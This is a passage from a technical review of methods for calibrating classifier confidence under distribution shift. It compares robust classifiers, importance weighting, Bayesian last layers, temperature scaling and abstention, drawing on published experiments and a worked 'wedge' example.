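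They also used four real datasets with two labels, about mushrooms, cars, games of tic-tac-toe and nursery applications. They trained on deliberately biased samples and tested on unbiased ones, repeating this 50 times per dataset. Their log loss uses logarithms to base 2, so a constant guess of 50% scores 1. The robust classifier scored significantly below 1 on all four datasets. Both kinds of logistic regression scored significantly above 1 on three of them, even with a heavy penalty on large weights. They did better than the robust classifier on the nursery data, where the pattern they had learned from the biased sample also held for the other inputs.

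Scoring below 1 is a modest achievement, since a classifier can do it with predictions that stay close to 50%. But the comparison supports the explanation, because the methods that extrapolated confidently did worse than guessing on three of the four datasets.

### How importance weighting can cause overconfidence

Importance weighting multiplies each training example's loss by r(x), so the rarest kinds of example can gain the most weight. Liu and Ziebart point out that a few examples often dominate the weighted loss, and that a classifier fitted mostly to those few tends to be overconfident. Suppose three patients carry almost all the weight, and each had a 70% probability of being ill. There is a 34% chance that all three are ill, and the weighted loss is then lowest when the classifier is nearly certain that patients like them are ill.

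The effective sample size is usually estimated by dividing the number of training examples by the average squared ratio. In the earlier example of two normal distributions centred at 0 and 2, that average is e⁴, or about 55, so with a thousand training examples the effective sample size is about 18. If the two distributions have the same centre but the later inputs have more than twice the variance, the average squared ratio is infinite, and the theoretical guarantees that Liu and Ziebart cite for importance weighting don't apply.

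Importance weighting can still move the boundary in the right direction, because it changes which labelled examples have the most influence. It improved the linear model in the UK Biobank data this way. But it requires labelled examples from the new region. The wedge example has none, and r(x) is 0.5 for every training input, so weighting changes nothing and the classifier still gives the wrong label with 98% confidence at (1.5, 1).

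### When the robust classifier is too cautious

In their 2017 paper, Liu and Ziebart objected that their own classifier can give nearly equal probabilities to all labels wherever training data are scarce if there are many input variables. This makes its predictions useless. It happens because small differences in each variable multiply, for example when the training inputs are independent standard normal variables and the shift moves each mean by half a standard deviation.

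| Number of input variables | Median ratio among later inputs (training density on top) | Confidence if θ · φ(x) is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.29 | 76% |
| 100 | 0.000004 | 50% |

The ratio is equally small if 99 of the 100 variables are irrelevant to the label. Ordinary logistic regression might then still classify nearly every later input correctly, and the robust classifier would lose that accuracy without gaining anything.

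Liu and Ziebart addressed this by replacing the training density in the formula with the density of a "generalisation distribution", which covers the inputs where developers expect the training averages to hold. Setting it equal to the training distribution gives the original robust classifier, while setting it equal to the shifted distribution makes the ratio 1 everywhere and gives importance weighting. In an example with 5% wrong labels, log loss on the later inputs improved as they widened this distribution, but worsened again when they went all the way to importance weighting.

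Developers can also make this assumption for only some variables. Choosing those variables well can improve the boundary as well as the confidence, but they can't check the choice because it concerns a region where they have no labels.

### Estimated density ratios in deep networks

In *Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration Under Domain Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) applied the same formula to images. The density of an image is hard to estimate, so they trained a second network to distinguish training images from later, unlabelled ones. With equal numbers of each, if the second network gives an image a 20% probability of being a training image, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The formula then reduces a logit of 4 to 1.

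The two networks train together, and the classification loss also affects the estimated density ratio. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that the estimate may differ from the true ratio. The estimate mostly stayed between 0.1 and 10, which avoids the extreme caution in the last row of the table above.

One test used ImageNetV2, a newer set of test images for the ImageNet classes. For each image, the dataset records how often people selected it as an example of its class.

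| Share of people who selected the image | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20% | 26.9% | 26.2% | 1.3% |
| 20 to 40% | 18.2% | 17.5% | 0.4% |
| 40 to 60% | 13.4% | 12.8% | 0.1% |
| 60 to 80% | 6.7% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| 80 to 100% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 0.2% |

The figures in the last column are hard to trust, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier would typically show a gap of about 1 point by chance on 2,000 images classified with 50% accuracy. On three other image collections, the new method was better calibrated than ordinary training but tended to be underconfident, which is more believable for a method designed to be cautious.

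Images that few people selected also had lower estimated ratios. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the ratio reflects how hard an image is. But ambiguous images are hard even when they were common in training, so the ratio may combine rarity with ambiguity. The table can't show how much of the improvement came from each.

Wang and colleagues also used the less extreme probabilities to move the boundary. Their method labels the later images, adds those it labelled most confidently to the training data, and repeats. When the training images were synthetic and the later ones were real, average accuracy over 12 categories was 83.8%, compared with 52.4% without adaptation and 78.1% for an earlier method of the same kind.

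This self-training assumes that the most confident predictions are usually right. In the wedge example, logistic regression violates that assumption, so it would add the point (1.5, 1) to its training data with the less likely label and become more confident in that label. A classifier that gives 50% there would leave the point out, so lower confidence can indirectly help move a boundary by keeping wrong labels out of the training data.

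### A temperature for each level of atypicality

Instead of estimating a density ratio, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the atypicality of each input, which requires no data from a shifted distribution. They first fitted a separate temperature to each group of inputs and found that the more atypical groups needed higher ones. A single temperature is a compromise that can make some groups worse. They then replaced it with the formula

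log(new probability of label k) = c(a) · log(old probability of label k) + S_k + constant,

where a is the input's atypicality, c(a) is a quadratic function and S_k is a number for each label. A small c(a) has the same effect as a high temperature. The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With two labels, the new logit is c(a) times the old one plus S_1 − S_0. Multiplying by a positive c(a) changes only the confidence, but the added term moves the boundary. If S_1 − S_0 is 0.5, a typical input with c(a) = 1 gets label 1 when its old logit is above −0.5, while an atypical input with c(a) = 0.25 gets label 1 when its old logit is above −2. The added term therefore changes the labels of atypical inputs more easily. Rare classes tended to need larger values of S_k.

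The method improved calibration on balanced datasets and improved both calibration and accuracy on datasets with rare classes. It did about as well as a competing method with millions of parameters, although it has only three parameters plus one per class.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested it on photographs of skin conditions. Accuracy was at least 69% in every skin-tone group, compared with at most 63% under ordinary temperature scaling or a separate temperature for each skin tone. Temperature scaling never changes the predicted label, so the class terms must account for the difference. The highest ECE in any group was 7.2%, close to the lowest that the other two methods achieved in any group, which was 6.2%.

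The experiments split labelled data at random into one part for fitting the correction and another for testing it, so the labels that moved the boundary came from the same distribution as the test data. The results are evidence that atypical inputs need a different correction from typical ones, but not that a correction learned before a shift will still be right afterwards.

### Uncertainty about the final layer's weights

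Bayesian methods lower confidence when many different weights would fit the training data about equally well. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that it is enough to do this for a network's final layer. They replace the layer's single weight vector by a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For an input with final features φ, the logit then has mean μ · φ and variance v = φᵀΣφ. Averaging the sigmoid over this distribution gives approximately

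probability of label 1 = σ(μ · φ / √(1 + πv/8)).

An input with a mean logit of 4 gets a probability of 97% if the logit's variance is 1 and 65% if the variance is 100. To find Σ for a trained network, Kristiadi and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which measures how sharply the training loss rises when the weights change. The weights' variance is large in directions where the training data barely constrain them.

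The formula gives 50% only when the mean logit is 0, so the learned boundary doesn't move. Kristiadi and colleagues present this as an advantage because the correction can't reduce accuracy, but it also can't fix any misclassifications.

Whether the method lowers confidence in the right places depends on the model family. The quadratic model of the blood marker was correctly specified, but with 1,000 patients the standard error of its logit at x = 3 was about 7. The true logit there is 0. If one sample gave a logit of 7, the Bayesian formula would lower the confidence from 99.9% to 83%.

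In the wedge example, by contrast, confidence in the wrong label barely falls. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, with x1 spread evenly between −3 and 0 and x2 normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. These examples determine all three weights of the logistic regression precisely, so the variance at (1.5, 1) is only about 0.2, and confidence falls from 98.2% to 97.9%. With more training data, it would fall even less.

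Suppose the model has an extra input, max(0, x1), which would allow its boundary to bend at x1 = 0. This input is 0 for every training example, so training doesn't change the distribution of its weight. If that distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, the variance at (1.5, 1) is about 225 and the confidence falls to 60%, but the predicted label is still wrong. A Bayesian classifier's confidence can thus reflect uncertainty about a bend in the boundary only if its model family allows for one.

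Far from the training data, the method limits confidence but doesn't necessarily make it low. As an input moves outwards along a ray, the mean and standard deviation of its logit eventually both grow in proportion to the distance, so their ratio settles at a constant. For example, if the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1 at some point on the ray, and both grow in this way from there, confidence rises from 97% towards a limit of 99.8%. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig solve this problem by adding variance that grows with the cube of the distance, so that all labels tend towards equal probability. The addition doesn't change the average output, so it doesn't move the boundary. In its basic form, it also has little effect close to the training data, where many inputs in a wedge may lie.

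### One temperature fitted on familiar data

Temperature scaling takes much less computation, but no temperature can bring the expected log loss in the wedge below 0.69. Getting close to 0.69 would take a temperature so high that the classifier would be useless on every other input. A high temperature is also unnecessary on familiar data, because the classifier makes few errors there.

Labels from the new region would not help enough if developers used them only to fit a temperature. Suppose a classifier has 98% confidence in all its predictions. Half of its inputs are familiar, and it classifies about 98% of those correctly. The other half are like the point (1.5, 1), and it classifies about 12% of those correctly. A temperature of about 20 would lower every confidence to 55%, which equals the average accuracy. The classifier would then be calibrated overall, but 43 points underconfident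 on the familiar inputs and 43 points overconfident on the others.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured how much temperature scaling helps on satellite and aerial images. They froze 15 pretrained networks and one untrained baseline that computes random features, then trained a linear classifier on the features of each. They fitted the temperature on 400 clear images and then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or blur to the test images. At the third of five levels of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%.

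| Networks pretrained on | ECE under cloud, uncorrected | ECE under cloud, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | 40.0% | 40.3% |
| Ordinary photographs | 24.1% | 25.1% |

Without cloud, the average ECE was below 4% in both groups. The temperature that suited clear images thus did nothing for cloudy ones.

Averaging five linear classifiers helped somewhat at this level of cloud, but not reliably. For one network, it lowered the ECE by 2.6 points at the third level and raised it by 2.7 at the fifth. All five used the same features and differed only in their random starting points and the order of training examples, so their predictions were probably similar.

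Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which gives a distribution over possible functions, was more effective. It roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud with similar accuracy, but raised the expected calibration error (ECE) on clear images from 3.6% to 10.8%.

Lehmann and colleagues also found that cloud, noise and blur changed features less in the networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images than in those pretrained on ordinary photographs. The satellite networks still lost about as much accuracy and were more overconfident. If an image's features barely change when its content becomes unrecognisable, a correction that uses only these features will barely change either. One satellite network, Panopticon, had similarly stable features but the fewest confident errors of all, so stable features can't fully explain the overconfidence.

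As with strong blur, these errors don't all lie between the learned and true boundaries, because at the highest level, the cloud covers the whole image and may hide its contents.

### Comparisons on natural shifts

The methods that work best under artificial distortions may differ from those that work best under the shifts that occur in practice. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks for eight tasks, using animal images, mammograms, tissue slides and other images. The shifts included new scanners, places and subtypes. Class frequencies also changed in four of the tasks, so the shifts in those four were not pure covariate shifts.

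Roschewitz and colleagues corrected single networks most effectively by adding pictures of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the data on which they fitted the correction. They added about one texture for every ten ordinary images. This improved calibration after the shift on all eight tasks, and temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a method designed for shifts.

Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so fitting it with the textures can't have helped the classifier distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones. It must have made the classifier less confident about all images. As a result, calibration on familiar images often got worse, the same trade-off Lehmann and colleagues found with a Gaussian process.

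A more direct test of tying confidence to the amount of training data is density-aware calibration, which adjusts the temperature for each image based on the distance between its features and those of the nearest training images. It helped substantially on mammograms, made some corrections worse on tissue slides and had little effect on several other tasks. These mixed results may be due more to the measure than to the idea, because distance in feature space only indirectly measures how much relevant training data a network has had.

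Networks pretrained on large general image collections were better calibrated after a shift than networks trained from scratch, with every correction tested. They also classified better. Broader pretraining adds data from more of the input space, so it can improve both the boundary and the confidence.

Averaging three networks also helped, especially when each was temperature-scaled separately first. Adding textures often worsened the calibration of these averages, perhaps because averaging had already lowered their confidence enough.

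### Using unlabelled inputs from the shifted distribution

Dong and colleagues turned their expectation consistency condition into a training loss. A second classifier, trained on the same labelled data and the same internal features, estimates the true label probabilities. When training inputs and later inputs get similar outputs from the main classifier, the loss penalises any difference between the two groups' average estimates. The method requires unlabelled inputs from the shifted distribution and assumes that the labelling rule is unchanged.

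In their hardest test, networks trained on two collections of handwritten digits classified photographs of house numbers. The table gives the ECE on the house numbers.

| Method | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | DenseNet40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9% | 68.2% | 80.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 61.3% | 68.1% | 77.2% |
| TransCal (importance weighting) | 63.7% | 59.4% | 72.9% |
| Distributionally robust learning (density ratio) | 23.7% | 40.1% | 42.0% |
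| Expectation consistency loss | 21.5% | 36.8% | 38.4% |
| Calibration with labels from the house numbers | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Distributionally robust learning and the new loss lowered ECE the most, but the new loss changed accuracy by only +1.7, +2.1 and −1.2 points for the three networks. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so if the original ECE was all overconfidence, the uncorrected LeNet-5 classified at most 38% of the house numbers correctly. Nearly all of its errors remained after the correction.

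The last row shows how much labels helped calibration, but not how much they improved accuracy. Without labels, even the best method had an ECE at least 20 times as high.

The second classifier is a weak point because the loss doesn't measure mistakes that it shares with the main one. In the wedge example, a second logistic regression trained on the same data would also give label 1 a probability of 98% at (1.5, 1), so the two averages would match and the loss would be zero. The method can therefore help only if the second classifier is closer to the truth than the main one in the new region.

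### Distance as a reason to abstain

Developers could let a classifier abstain on inputs far from its training data instead of lowering its confidence. Gogulapati (2026) tested this in *ShiftGuard* with a CIFAR-10 network that was 92.9% accurate. The test measured the distance between an image's features and the average features of the class the network predicted. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one.

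| Signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 92.3% |
| Feature distance | 82.2% |
| Confidence, entropy and distance combined | 88.1% |

Adding distance to entropy made the signal worse. Gogulapati also chose thresholds that guaranteed an error rate of at most 5% among accepted predictions, with 95% statistical confidence. With 1,000 labelled images for choosing the threshold, entropy alone accepted 84.8% of the test images and the combination accepted 80.6%. With 250 labelled images, no threshold on distance alone or on the combination could meet the guarantee.

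The test used one network and one dataset, with no shift in the inputs. Kalita and Singh had found that errors on undistorted CIFAR-10 images lie mostly near the learned boundary, where confidence is already low, so measuring distance added little. Distance could be more useful for detecting confident errors. Under heavy cloud, Lehmann and colleagues found that rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions no longer improved accuracy. But Su and colleagues' results on new subtypes suggest that feature distance can miss unfamiliar images too.

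### What moves the boundary

In the wedge example, a modest number of labels would be enough to find the true boundary. Suppose developers add the input max(0, x1) to the model and collect 50 labelled examples at x1 = 1.5, with x2 spread evenly between −1 and 3. If the slope is known, these examples locate the boundary at x1 = 1.5 with a standard error of about 0.14, compared with the original error of 1.5. The extra input is necessary because a straight boundary couldn't fit both sides, and the labels are necessary to determine the size of the bend.

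An assumption can take the place of labels if it is correct. If the developers knew from other research that the true boundary rises at 45 degrees to the right of x1 = 0, they could fix the weight of max(0, x1) at −4, and the model would be right everywhere. But if they got the direction of the bend wrong and fixed the weight at +4, the learned boundary would be at −1.5 when x1 = 1.5, twice as far from the true one as before. Both versions would fit the training data equally well.
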